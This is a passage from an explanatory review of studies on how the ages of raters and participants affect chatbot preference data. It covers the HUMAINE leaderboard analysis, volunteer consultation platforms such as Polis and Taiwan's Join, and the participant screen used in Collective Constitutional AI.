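Occhipinti and colleagues applied a similar method to 23 open models. They asked each to rate the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of a text on a five-point scale, and recorded the probability it gave to each rating. They then compared those probabilities with the ratings from people in eight age bands, from 18–24 to 60–69:

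similarity = 1 − (movement needed ÷ 4)

The movement is the smallest shift that would turn one set of ratings into the other. Similarity ranges from 0 for the worst possible mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. For example, moving 10% of the ratings by two points is a movement of 0.2, which gives a similarity of 0.95.

Eleven of the models came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a model trained further to follow instructions. The base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

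One would expect a shift from old to young if preference labels from mostly young raters had shaped the later training. But instruction training also includes example replies and text written by other AI models, and the study could not show which part caused the shift. The age pattern also varied more between tasks than the race and gender patterns did, and the largest gaps were between racial groups rather than age groups. A model's ratings of rude comments may also be a poor guide to whose taste its replies match.

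Occhipinti and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person of a given age. This did not reliably make the instruction-tuned models more or less similar to any age band. Developers who lack older raters would therefore gain little by asking these models to imitate them.

The third study appears to show the opposite pattern. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small models flag harmful content and looked for the human raters the models most resembled. They profiled each rater by how unexpected that person's labels were, given the model's predictions. They built the model's own profile, the "ghost annotator", from the cases where it gave a label that no human had given. They then took the quarter of raters closest to the ghost and checked which groups those raters belonged to.

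If demographic group made no difference, 25% of every group would be in that closest quarter. When the researchers built the ghost from three of their four datasets, the lowest share was 21% to 22%, among men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and the highest was 28% to 29%, among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

These results reflect where people live more than how old they are, and do not show a bias against the young once region and gender are taken into account. Of the ten groups compared, eight were aged 18 to 30 and none was over 50. Women aged 18 to 30 from India were closer to the models than average, at 27% to 28%, while Indian men aged 30 to 50 were slightly further away, at 24%. Young women from sub-Saharan Africa were also further away than average.

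The finding was less stable when the ghost came from the fourth dataset, which also supplied the human raters. Only two of the four models were then furthest from young men from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues attribute the close agreement in the other results to biases in the text all the models learned from. The agreement could also be partly due to their method, which reduces every model and rater to three numbers.

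The three studies do not identify one age group that AI models favour. Santurkar and colleagues' result and the instruction-tuned models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study both suggest that models are further from older Americans, while the base models tend to be closer to them. *The Ghost Annotator* includes nobody old enough to resolve this difference.

### Age, generation and experience with AI

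If a study in 2026 found that 70-year-olds prefer warmer replies than 30-year-olds do, the difference could have several causes. Growing older may have changed what they want. People born around 1956 may have learned different manners, which they will keep for life. Or the older group may have used chatbots less, and may come to like brisk lists once they are used to them.

These explanations have different consequences for developers. If ageing is the cause, today's 30-year-olds will eventually want warmer replies too, and every future dataset will need older raters. If the cause is generational (a cohort effect), 80-year-olds will hold the preference in 2036, and it will slowly disappear. If the cause is inexperience, the gap could close within a few years, and preference labels collected from beginners would become outdated.

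A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because a person's age when surveyed determines their year of birth to within a year. DICES records generations and POPQUORN records age bands, but in data collected at one time both group raters by age. The topic differences in PRISM probably have mixed causes. People of any generation stop looking for work when they retire, but an interest in elections could come from age or upbringing.

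Experience with AI is easier to study because it can change quickly while a person's age barely changes. Among the people who returned for PRISM-X, the share using AI models every day rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Kirk and colleagues showed them the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed the instructions still reflected their preferences. Just under half made changes, mostly small ones. A wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%.

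This is some evidence against the idea that beginners' preferences vanish with practice. But people may tend to agree with their own earlier words, and in the original PRISM study, stated preferences matched actual choices only weakly. The reported figures also combine all ages, so they do not show whether older participants changed more than younger ones.

Researchers can instead compare older and younger people who use chatbots equally often. This removes differences in current use, but daily use is much rarer among people over 65, so those who do it may be unusual for their age in other ways, such as education or enthusiasm for technology. A study could therefore find no difference between daily users aged 25 and 70 even if the two age groups differ as a whole. Two years is too short to show how ageing affects people's preferences, so following the same people for longer would help.

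## A 2026 study in which age divided chatbot preferences more than ethnicity or politics

The datasets described so far had few older participants or came from studies that weren't designed to compare age groups. HUMAINE, a project run by the recruitment platform Prolific, recruited by age from the start. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports its results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who compared 28 chatbots. Age groups disagreed about the chatbots more than ethnic or political groups did. This is good evidence that older and younger people differ on average, but the study reports the difference mainly in ranks, which can make small gaps look large.

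### What participants did

The researchers set out to recruit people from 22 groups: three age bands (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Someone who belonged to several groups could take part once for each. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a typical session took about 15 minutes.

Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, whose replies appeared side by side. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Participants then picked a winner or a tie in four categories: task performance; communication style; fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. Last, they chose an overall winner. An AI monitor warned people who typed careless messages and removed those who received three warnings, who made up fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

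This produced 119,890 judgements, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgements each. That is roughly one comparison per participant, so no individual's taste could have much influence on HUMAINE's results. In Anthropic's early project, by contrast, about 20 people produced most of the labels.

An algorithm chose which chatbots each person saw. It ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 groups and favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict. This made each comparison more informative, but it also meant older and younger people judged different mixes of pairs.

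### From choices to rankings

Petrova and colleagues turned the choices into scores with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. Every chatbot has a baseline skill, θ. The model then adds a small adjustment, up or down, for the participant's age group, another for their ethnic group and a third for their politics. If u is the sum of a chatbot's three adjustments, the advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B is:

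η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) ÷ √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of each outcome are:

A wins = e^η ÷ Z

tie = ν ÷ Z

B wins = e^(−η) ÷ Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The term ν sets how common ties are, and each of the five questions has its own value.

In an invented comparison of two chatbots, A and B, A's baseline skill is 0.10 higher than B's, ν is 0.22, and the adjustments for ethnicity and politics cancel out. A appeals more to younger people and B to older ones.

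| Age | A's age adjustment | B's age adjustment | η | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 54.7% | 9.7% | 35.6% |
| 35–54 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 38.0% |
| 55+ | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.07 | 41.8% | 9.9% | 48.3% |

For people aged 55 and over, A's adjustment is 0.30 lower than B's. Divided by √3, this difference is 0.17, which is more than A's lead of 0.10, so B becomes more likely to win.

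For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues weighted each group's adjustments by its share in the census, a method called post-stratification. If the three age bands made up 30%, 32% and 38% of adults, A's lead in the example would fall only from 0.10 to about 0.09. A would still rank above B overall, even though the largest age band prefers B.

The size of the adjustments depends on a number called τ, which the statistical model estimates separately for each trait. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the project's first results, compares τ to a volume control. If people of the same age make consistently similar choices, τ for age rises and the age adjustments grow. If there is no clear pattern, τ falls and the adjustments shrink towards zero, which guards against reading too much into chance differences.

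Before any data are added, the statistical model treats τ as small, with an average of 1/12 (0.083). With ν as in the example, an adjustment of that size would raise a chatbot's chance of beating an equally good rival from 45.0% to 47.2%. The same starting assumption applies to age, ethnicity and politics, so it did not bias the analysis towards finding that age mattered most.

### Ranks and ties by age

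Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged the differences between each chatbot's rank in each group and its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

If a group's ranking of the 28 chatbots were unrelated to the overall ranking, a chatbot's place in the two would differ by about 9.3 on average. The age groups therefore agreed about much of the ranking, though less than the other groups did.

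The clearest example is Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral. It ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and came first in the older group in both countries. Magistral Medium's rank also varied by country. Among people aged 55 and over, it was five places lower in the UK than in the US, a bigger gap than the four places between younger and older Americans.

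Older participants also chose "tie" more often. When picking an overall winner, those aged 55 and over chose it in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the three age bands, the margin of error on that difference would be about one percentage point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest band to 39% in the oldest, while on communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages.

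Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people declare fewer ties because they have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. Another possible explanation is that older people saw more pairs of closely matched chatbots, because each group had its own tournaments. The published tie rates are not adjusted for this. The statistical model also has no separate tie term for each age group, so it can account for extra ties among older people only by treating the chatbots as closer in skill for them.

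In HUMAINE, 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety were ties. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe may have no basis for judging its ethics. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with more specialised conversations. HUMAINE is therefore weak evidence about whether older and younger raters would label harmful replies differently.

### How much could be chance?

A chatbot's score is its expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If its chance of winning each match rose by three percentage points and its chance of losing fell by the same amount, its score would rise by 27 × 0.03, or about 0.8 points. That would move a chatbot in the middle of the table up two or three places if neighbouring chatbots there were 0.3 points apart.

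Sampling error could have a similar effect. If 24,000 comparisons were spread evenly over 28 chatbots and six age groups (three in each country), each chatbot would appear about 285 times per group. The standard error on its win rate, counting ties as half, would be about 2.8 percentage points. Ranks calculated directly from the votes could therefore move two or three places by chance. The study's actual calculation is less sensitive to chance because it pools all the comparisons and shrinks inconsistent adjustments.

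Petrova and colleagues report that Magistral Medium and two Grok chatbots, which ranked just below the top two, had scores with closely overlapping margins of uncertainty, and that many lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. Magistral Medium's fall from second to tenth in the UK could therefore reflect a large drop in its appeal or a modest one that put it below several chatbots with similar scores.

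Estimates of τ would help to settle this, because they measure the size of the adjustments directly. Petrova and colleagues name τ as their measure of disagreement but publish neither its values nor their uncertainty. They prefer rank shifts and tie rates because these are easier to interpret. Those measures are reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but readers need the τ estimates and their uncertainty to judge how strong the age effect is.

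Still, the size of the groups suggests that the larger shift for age is not just noise. HUMAINE has six age groups, eight ethnic groups and eight political groups, so the age groups are larger on average. If chance alone caused the shifts, we would expect larger ones in the smaller groups, but the ethnic and political shifts were about half the size of the age shift.

A better check would shuffle the participants' ages at random, recalculate the average rank shift, and repeat this many times. The real figure of 2.8 places would be strong evidence that preferences differ by age if shuffled ages typically gave a shift of 1, but weak evidence if they gave 2.5. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) includes a similar comparison for Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. Rankings there differed substantially more between languages than between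 random groups of votes. Petrova and colleagues report no such baseline for age.

### Topics, education and other explanations

As in PRISM, participants chose their own subjects, so even if the age difference is real, it could come from what older people talked about. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport, technology and cooking. If older people asked more about health, they might have favoured a chatbot that gives good medical answers.

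Both chatbots in a comparison received identical messages, so neither got an easier conversation, but the conversations of older and younger people may still have differed. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control how complex the tasks were, and Prolific said in 2025 that it planned to study how topics interact with demographics. Prolific also defends letting people choose their topics, arguing that they can judge answers better on subjects they know. Whether the age differences in preference come from the choice of topic may not matter to a company choosing a chatbot for older customers, since those customers will bring their own topics too, but it matters more to a developer that gives all its raters the same requests.

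The analysis accounts for ethnicity and politics but not for gender, education or income. If the older participants included more men or fewer graduates than the younger ones, some of the apparent age effect could be due to gender or education. Petrova and colleagues list gender, education and socioeconomic status as factors to add in future work.

The study also checked whether age has the same effect in every ethnic and political group, as its formula assumes, but only for how often people tied, not for which chatbot they preferred. In the US, age and politics acted almost independently, with combinations of the two accounting for only 7.0% of the variation in tie rates between groups, beyond their separate effects. The figure was 35.2% in the UK, and for age and ethnicity it was 41.3% in the US and 28.9% in the UK. Some of this may be noise. The smallest American subgroup had about 170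 observations, which gives a tie rate near 10% a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and the largest combined effect in the US was only 2.0 points.

All of the older participants were members of Prolific, whose older members tend to be more experienced with technology than other people their age. Petrova and colleagues criticise open voting sites for relying on whoever turns up, and their own method of recruiting by group and applying census weights is a clear improvement. But the weights can only make Prolific's older members count for more. If those members use chatbots much as younger people do, HUMAINE may understate the age difference in the wider population. The oldest age band also starts at 55, so the results could differ again for people in their seventies.

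### Later results from the same project

HUMAINE's age finding has appeared in several releases. An earlier abstract for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which covered 27 chatbots, named age as the main source of disagreement. Prolific's review of 2025 reported the same finding, with nearly 27,000 participants and 29 chatbots. These releases are updates to one project and probably share most of their data, so they are not independent replications.

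The order of ethnicity and politics was less stable. In September 2025, Prolific reported moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political groups, but in the 2026 paper political groups disagreed slightly more than ethnic groups. The 2025 release also said that demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 chatbots and 23,707 people with data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This need not contradict the age finding, because the 1% mostly concerns the pattern of a person's answers rather than which chatbot they chose. One such pattern is a chatbot winning on every quality, and another is a chatbot winning overall despite losing on trust. Participants aged 18 to 34 and those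 aged 55 and over also used the rating questions in nearly the same way, which makes it less likely that the age gap comes from people understanding the questions differently.

Prolific also notes that a trait can predict little about individuals' preferences and still shift a group's ranking. Its current leaderboard sorts chatbots into statistical tiers so that readers do not take exact ranks too seriously. The post gives no new rank shift for age, but it reports that DeepSeek's chatbots and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Country may divide people about as much as age does, at least for some chatbots, but these are selected examples, whereas the age figure of 2.8 is an average over all the chatbots.

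In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, outside researchers Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used HUMAINE votes to test a method for choosing a mix of chatbots that no group finds very poor. They found many pairs of chatbots on which ethnic or political groups had opposite preferences, so the smaller rank shifts for those traits do not mean the groups agree. They did not group people by age, and nobody appears to have published an independent reanalysis that does.

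Such a reanalysis matters because the three researchers work for Prolific, which has a stake in the answer. Prolific advertises HUMAINE alongside the preference data and human evaluations it sells to AI developers, and a finding that age matters gives those customers a reason to pay for samples with the right ages. But the researchers released the votes with each participant's age, so others can repeat the calculation. Prolific has also published the 1% figure, which makes demographic samples look less useful. In its follow-up, however, Prolific proposes psychological profiles as a better explanation of how people differ, and it could sell those too because it has a large pool of participants.

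### From finished chatbots to training data

HUMAINE's participants compared finished chatbots from different companies, and the study did not train any. The chatbots differed in style, length, knowledge and speed, which participants could notice because they could watch the replies appear. Raters who produce preference labels often compare two replies from the same chatbot, which may differ in only one or two of these ways. Older people could therefore dislike Magistral Medium and still agree with younger people about which of its two draft replies is better.

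Rank shifts also don't measure how far a young pool of raters would distort a set of labels, which depends on the difference between age groups in percentage points. In the invented comparison, A wins 60.6% of the decisive votes among people aged 18 to 34 and 46.3% among those aged 55 and over, a difference of 14.3 points. If the pool had only these two groups, and older people supplied 12% of the labels instead of 40%, it would overstate A's support by 0.28 × 14.3, or about 4 points. If the real difference were 3 points, the error would be less than 1 point, but that difference could still move a chatbot several places in a ranking where scores are close.

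Petrova and colleagues warn that developers who train on feedback from a narrow, technically minded group could produce chatbots that suit other people less and less. HUMAINE makes that more plausible because it shows the kind of group difference this would require, but it did not follow any chatbot through training.

Prolific's later analysis gives another reason to be cautious about training on votes between different chatbots. Across all the votes, a reply that was one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 12% after Prolific adjusted for each chatbot's general strength, so most of the apparent reward for flattery came from other differences between the chatbots. Similarly, a developer who learns that older people prefer Gemini still does not know whether to reward its tone, its accuracy or the length of its replies. Researchers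 could find out by showing people of different ages the same requests, with pairs of replies that differ in one quality at a time.

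## Who turns up to volunteer deliberation tools, 2014 to 2026

Prolific paid HUMAINE's participants and recruited them by age. The organisers of an open consultation usually publish a link, without paying people or recruiting them by age. The people who respond are those who hear about it, care about the subject and have the time.

Volunteer participation can produce a young group or an old one. Most members of a Taiwanese government website were in their twenties or thirties, while speakers at planning meetings in Massachusetts were nearly 59 on average. For several of the best-known tools, nobody appears to have published participants' ages.

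### Taking part in a Polis conversation

Volunteers usually get a link to a Polis conversation from the organiser, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Guide polis for participants*, written for the climate group's supporters. They see one statement at a time, such as "Buses should run later on Sundays", vote to agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements of up to 140 characters. They cannot reply to each other directly, and their votes count even if they don't vote on every statement, according to *Participants*, a guide from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis.

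As votes come in, the software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups.

Most volunteers vote on statements but don't write any. The Computational Democracy Project reports roughly ten voters for every person who writes a statement, so a conversation with 1,000 participants might have 100 writers. If 20 of the participants were over 65 and as likely to write as anyone else, there would be about a 12% chance that none of those 20 wrote a statement.

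### Interest, free time and contacts

Volunteers have to care about a subject to take part, whereas paid raters will work on almost any subject if the pay is good enough. The age mix of volunteers can therefore change from one consultation to the next on the same website. Questions about school timetables and pensions, for example, would probably attract people of different ages.

Free time also affects who takes part, especially when the organiser asks for a lot of it. Signing a petition takes a few minutes. vTaiwan, a volunteer project that grew out of Taiwan's 2014 Sunflower protests, has used Polis to discuss new laws, and it also holds a two-hour online meeting every Wednesday evening. Students and office workers can attend that meeting more easily than people on night shifts or parents putting children to bed.

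Volunteers also have to hear about the consultation. An organiser who posts the link on social media will reach different people from one who writes to homeowners.

### Taiwan's Join platform

Nobody appears to have published the ages of vTaiwan's participants. Age figures exist for Join, a government website that opened in February 2015, where people propose and endorse petitions and comment on draft policies. But these figures conflict with the best-known account of who uses the site.

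Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has said that people aged around 15 and around 65 are the most active, because they have more time, and that activity does not decline until about age 70 or 75. On another occasion, Tang cited surveys and analytics of a site with more than 10 million unique visitors as evidence for this pattern.

The National Development Council, the government body that runs Join, surveyed the site's members for its *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020) and found that their ages had a single peak, in the thirties. The council sent invitations to 41,269 email addresses, chosen at random from the 149,717 that had logged in between March and August 2020. It received 1,754 valid responses and compared them with an earlier survey of internet users aged 12 and over.

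| Age | Join members, 2020 | Taiwanese internet users, 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–19 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 0.7 |
| 20–29 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 1.3 |
| 30–39 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 1.9 |
| 40–49 | 22.9% | 19.9% | 1.2 |
| 50–59 | 7.9% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| 60 and over | 2.0% | 15.0% | 0.1 |

The response rate was only 4.3%, and older members may have been less willing to answer. But if people aged 60 and over had a proportionate share of the membership, everyone else must have been eight to nine times as likely to respond. The council's 2019 survey also found very few people in this age group (2.2%).

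Audrey Tang may have been describing activity, whereas the survey counted people. A few teenagers and pensioners could post a great deal, and Tang has also said that people aged 18 and around 80 started some of the most active petitions. But the survey offers little evidence that older members were unusually active. Of the 35 respondents aged 60 or over, 37% had not taken part in any of the site's activities, compared with 16% of those in their twenties. That sample is too small to settle the matter, and Tang may have had visitor data that the survey did not cover. The survey is better evidence of members' ages than Tang's account because the council published its method and numbers.

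Three-quarters of the members surveyed were in work, compared with 60.5% of internet users, and only 2.3% were retired. This casts doubt on the idea that volunteers are mainly people without jobs. On their latest visit, 91.6% had come to endorse a petition. Of those surveyed, 69% had first heard of Join on social networks, mostly through a post by a group or a stranger rather than a friend.

Join's age mix is much like Mechanical Turk's, so unpaid participation did not bring in the older people missing from paid work.

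### Barcelona, Reykjavik and Bowling Green

The organisers of other well-known projects have published large participation totals, but totals say little about age.

Barcelona has used Decidim, an open-source website for proposals and public consultations, since 2016. It had more than 32,000 registered participants by spring 2019, according to SISCODE's *Decidim Barcelona* (2019). The city has tried to include both older and younger people. Barcelona City Council's *Decidim Barcelona, technology to encourage participation* names the digital divide as an obstacle and mentions support points for residents. The council began adapting the site for children aged 8 to 13 in 2020 and ran a consultation for those aged 8 to 17 in 2024, according to its *Let's decide Barcelona, technology at the service of participation*. There appears to be no public age breakdown of participants to show whether these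 efforts worked. Jofre (2025), in a master's thesis on the platform, notes that researchers have rarely studied its users' experiences.

Better Reykjavik, which opened in 2010, lets residents of Iceland's capital post and debate ideas. The Citizens Foundation, the non-profit that created it, reports that over 70,000 people have taken part in a city of 120,000, though only 30,000 have registered. If all 70,000 were different residents, no age group's share of participants could be more than 1.7 times its share of the population (120,000 ÷ 70,000), even if everyone in the group took part. An age group could still be almost entirely missing, because the other 50,000 residents could include almost everyone over 70.

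People can post ideas on Better Reykjavik after signing in with Facebook, Twitter or an email address. They need an electronic ID or a password from their online bank to vote on neighbourhood budgets, according to The GovLab's *Collective Intelligence*. The stricter check could make voters' ages easier to establish but put off people who do not bank online.

The largest of these Polis exercises took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes, about 131 each, on the future of the city and the surrounding county (Polygraph, *We Asked. You answered*). A 2018 Polis conversation there drew just over 2,000 people (*The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*).

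*BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) describes the large outreach campaign behind the later exercise. The WKU Herald, the student newspaper at Western Kentucky University, reports that more than 100 local "listening partners", including the university's president and the city manager, signed up to help use the results. Outreach through such institutions could have brought in both students and older professionals, but the headline results include no ages, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

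A young group of participants might still have been representative, since Bowling Green's median age was 28.7 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Bowling Green, KY*. But that figure includes children and leaves out the rest of the county.

### Young men online, older residents at the town hall

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. It was closer to a quiz than a deliberation tool, but its users were volunteers and many gave their ages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.6 million decisions from people around the world (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). News coverage drew visitors, and the site was also popular on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK, according to *Inside the Moral Machine*.

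About 2.3 million people used the site between June 2016 and December 2017. Only 586,000 of them gave demographic details, in an optional survey, and 27% of those were women (Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*). Most respondents were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college.

One of the strongest preferences in the data was for saving young people over old people, with a gap of 49 percentage points. The evidence suggests that the users' youth was not the main reason, because Awad and colleagues found the same preference among the oldest quarter of respondents as among the youngest. But so many users were in their twenties and thirties that the oldest quarter probably included plenty of people in early middle age.

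Awad and colleagues also weighted the American respondents to match the population. They divided the respondents into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and had data for 280. Weighting barely changed the results, apart from the preference for saving pedestrians over passengers. But they point out that weighting assumes the people in each group who visited the site think like those who did not. They defend the open website because recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been almost impossible, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

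Public meetings in Massachusetts attracted a much older group. *Who Participates in Local Government* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) covers planning and zoning meetings about new housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. The researchers matched speakers' names and addresses from the minutes to the state's file of registered voters. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers and had ages for 2,566, who averaged 58.7 years old, compared with 50.9 for other voters in the same places.

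Age explains only part of the gap. Speakers had been registered at their current address for 17.4 years on average, against 11.8 for other voters, and had voted about twice as often. Among voters of the same sex and party with similar voting records and time at their address, an extra ten years of age raised the odds of speaking by only about 3% to 5%. The rules for announcing meetings may have added to the skew, because towns had to write to the owners of nearby land but not to their tenants. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked, renters were 39% of residents but 22% of speakers.

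Speakers' views also differed sharply from those of the public. Only 14.6% of comments supported the proposed housing, whereas in a 2010 referendum 56% of voters in these towns had backed a law promoting affordable housing. The comparison is imperfect, because people can support affordable housing in general but oppose a nearby project. Older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, so a younger group of speakers would not necessarily have been more supportive.

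A quiz that people can share online and finish in minutes seems likely to attract younger people than an evening meeting about a neighbour's building plans. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered. Join might have had more older members if the government had promoted it by post.

### Anonymous votes and unknown ages

Einstein and colleagues could look up speakers' ages years later because the minutes identified each speaker, but a Polis organiser who keeps only anonymous votes cannot look up participants' ages afterwards.

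Anonymity lets people vote on a divisive local issue without their neighbours or employer finding out. It also prevents readers from dismissing a statement because a 16-year-old or an 80-year-old wrote it. *Empowering local citizens* (2023), a Swiss study of a tool that helps voters compare candidates, suggests that anonymity can make online discussion more inclusive by hiding signs of age and gender.

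Without participants' ages, nobody can calculate a representation ratio for any age group or give its members' votes more weight. The organiser also cannot see during the consultation that older people are missing and seek them out. Virgile Deville made this point about outreach to Decidim's developers in *Basic socio-demographic data on participants*, reporting that public institutions increasingly wanted to know whom they were reaching so that they could adjust their outreach. Deville proposed recording details such as age, gender and address, encrypting them, and making them available for statistics. The developers have marked the proposal as implemented.

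A Polis organiser could similarly ask for an age band and store it separately from any name. An optional question leaves gaps, and about three-quarters of Moral Machine users' ages are unknown. Asking for age also carries some risk in a small town, where publishing the votes of the only participant over 80 might identify that person. Using broad age bands and publishing totals for each band would reduce this risk, but not when a band has only one or two people.

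### Agreement among the people who came

Organisers of open consultations reply that they are not running an opinion poll. The Computational Democracy Project describes Polis as a kind of "suggestion box" for finding statements that people with different views can all accept. One facilitator writes in nodescription's *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* that it can find "enough agreement to move together" rather than the truth. On this view, 7,000 self-selected residents can discover a workable idea that no pollster would have thought to ask about. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) likewise aims to identify shared priorities and recommend projects. The county's leader, Doug Gorman, was pleased that more than 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be*.

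The Moral Machine's creators make a similar case for open websites in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They argue that crowdsourcing should add to what policymakers know about the public's views, and that a popular answer is not automatically right.

This is a good argument for using volunteers to collect ideas, but a weaker one for calling the results a consensus, because people who don't take part can't propose or reject statements. For example, participants who all have smartphones might agree, whatever their politics, that the council should move its appointments to an app. If nobody over 75 takes part, the results will show no disagreement on the question.

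Missing participants can undermine a claim of consensus even when they could not have changed which side won. In an invented example, 80% of participants support a statement, but an age group that makes up a fifth of the population is absent. If the participants represent everyone else perfectly, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 64%, if everyone in the absent group opposes the statement, to 84%, if they all support it. A majority supports the statement in either case, but at 64% it does not have support across age groups.

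If only a few older people take part, their disagreement with a statement may be hard to see in the results. Polis forms opinion groups from votes, so 20 older people might end up in a group of 500 because they agree with its members about most things. If all 20 reject a statement that 80% of the others support, the group's support falls only to about 77%. An organiser who knew participants' ages could see that the older people had all rejected it.

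Organisers can also choose the participants. The organisers of We the People, a national project inspired by the Bowling Green exercise, recruited about 2,500 Americans to match the population on age, gender, race, education and party, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. A sample like that lets organisers check whether older and younger people agree with the same statements, provided they keep each person's age with the votes.

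## Age in publicly drafted AI principles, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose a demographically matched sample from PureSpectrum for Collective Constitutional AI, their project to hold a public vote on a chatbot's principles. This avoided the self-selection of an open consultation. They had also considered finding participants through social media adverts, opinion articles, their own contacts or groups for people who work in AI.

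Recruiting by age did not guarantee older people a proportionate say. Participants had to have been following AI, and the score used to decide which statements became principles did not factor in age.

### A screen for familiarity with AI

People who wanted to take part first answered two multiple-choice questions, one about the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about the kinds of news article they had read in the past four months. Only those who chose generative AI or ChatGPT both times could continue.

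Huang and colleagues added this screen because people in pilot runs had submitted confused and off-topic statements. The researchers had already tried other ways of explaining the subject. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

That figure comes from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried* (2023), and it measures whether people had heard of ChatGPT, which is a much easier test than the screen. Only 18% of adults had heard a lot about ChatGPT, while 39% had heard a little. Someone who had heard a little might well not have both read an article about it and talked about it in the past month, as the screen required. Unless interest grew quickly before the vote, the screen probably excluded more than the 42% who had heard nothing.

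Older people were less likely to pass. Pew Research Center found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to have heard of ChatGPT. In May 2023, *Older generations trail the nation on AI know-how* (Colton, 2023) reported a Fox News poll in which 65% of registered voters under 45 were familiar with AI technology such as ChatGPT, compared with 41% of those over 45. If the same rates applied to all adults, people over 45 would have been about 43% of those familiar with AI, although they are 54% of the adult population.

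The effect of screening on the age mix depends on when PureSpectrum applied its age targets, which Huang and colleagues do not report. If it screened people first and then filled a quota for each age group, the final sample would match the targets. If it invited an age-balanced group and then screened them, the sample would be too young.

Even with the right number of older people, the screen would have limited the sample to those who followed AI. Suppose 40% of older people pass the screen, and 60% of those who pass want a chatbot to answer medical questions directly. Among the other 60% of older people, who fail the screen, only 30% want this. Support among all older people is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%, but the vote would record 60%. Neither adding more older people who passed the same screen nor weighting by age would reduce this 18-point error.

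The screen did not require anyone to have used a chatbot. Such a requirement would have excluded nearly all people aged 65 and over. Later in 2023, about four in ten adults under 30 who had heard of ChatGPT had used it, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over, according to Westfair Online.

There is also a good reason to exclude people who don't know what a chatbot is, since their votes on its behaviour may mean little. But those people will still be affected if banks and doctors' surgeries start using chatbots, and a short explanation with examples might have let many of them give an opinion. Huang and colleagues recommend more education for participants in communities with little experience of AI, and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour to make clear what an abstract principle would mean in practice.

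The age gap in familiarity had not closed two years later. In early 2025, Pew Research Center found that 79% of adults had heard of ChatGPT. However, 53% of those under 30 had heard a lot about it, compared with 15% of those 65 and over. A project using the same screen at that time could still have selected an unusual group of older people.

### What the published data say about ages

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as "roughly representative". Anthropic's blog post about the project links to a file of anonymised participant demographics, but neither the post nor the later paper gives an age breakdown or compares the votes of older and younger people.

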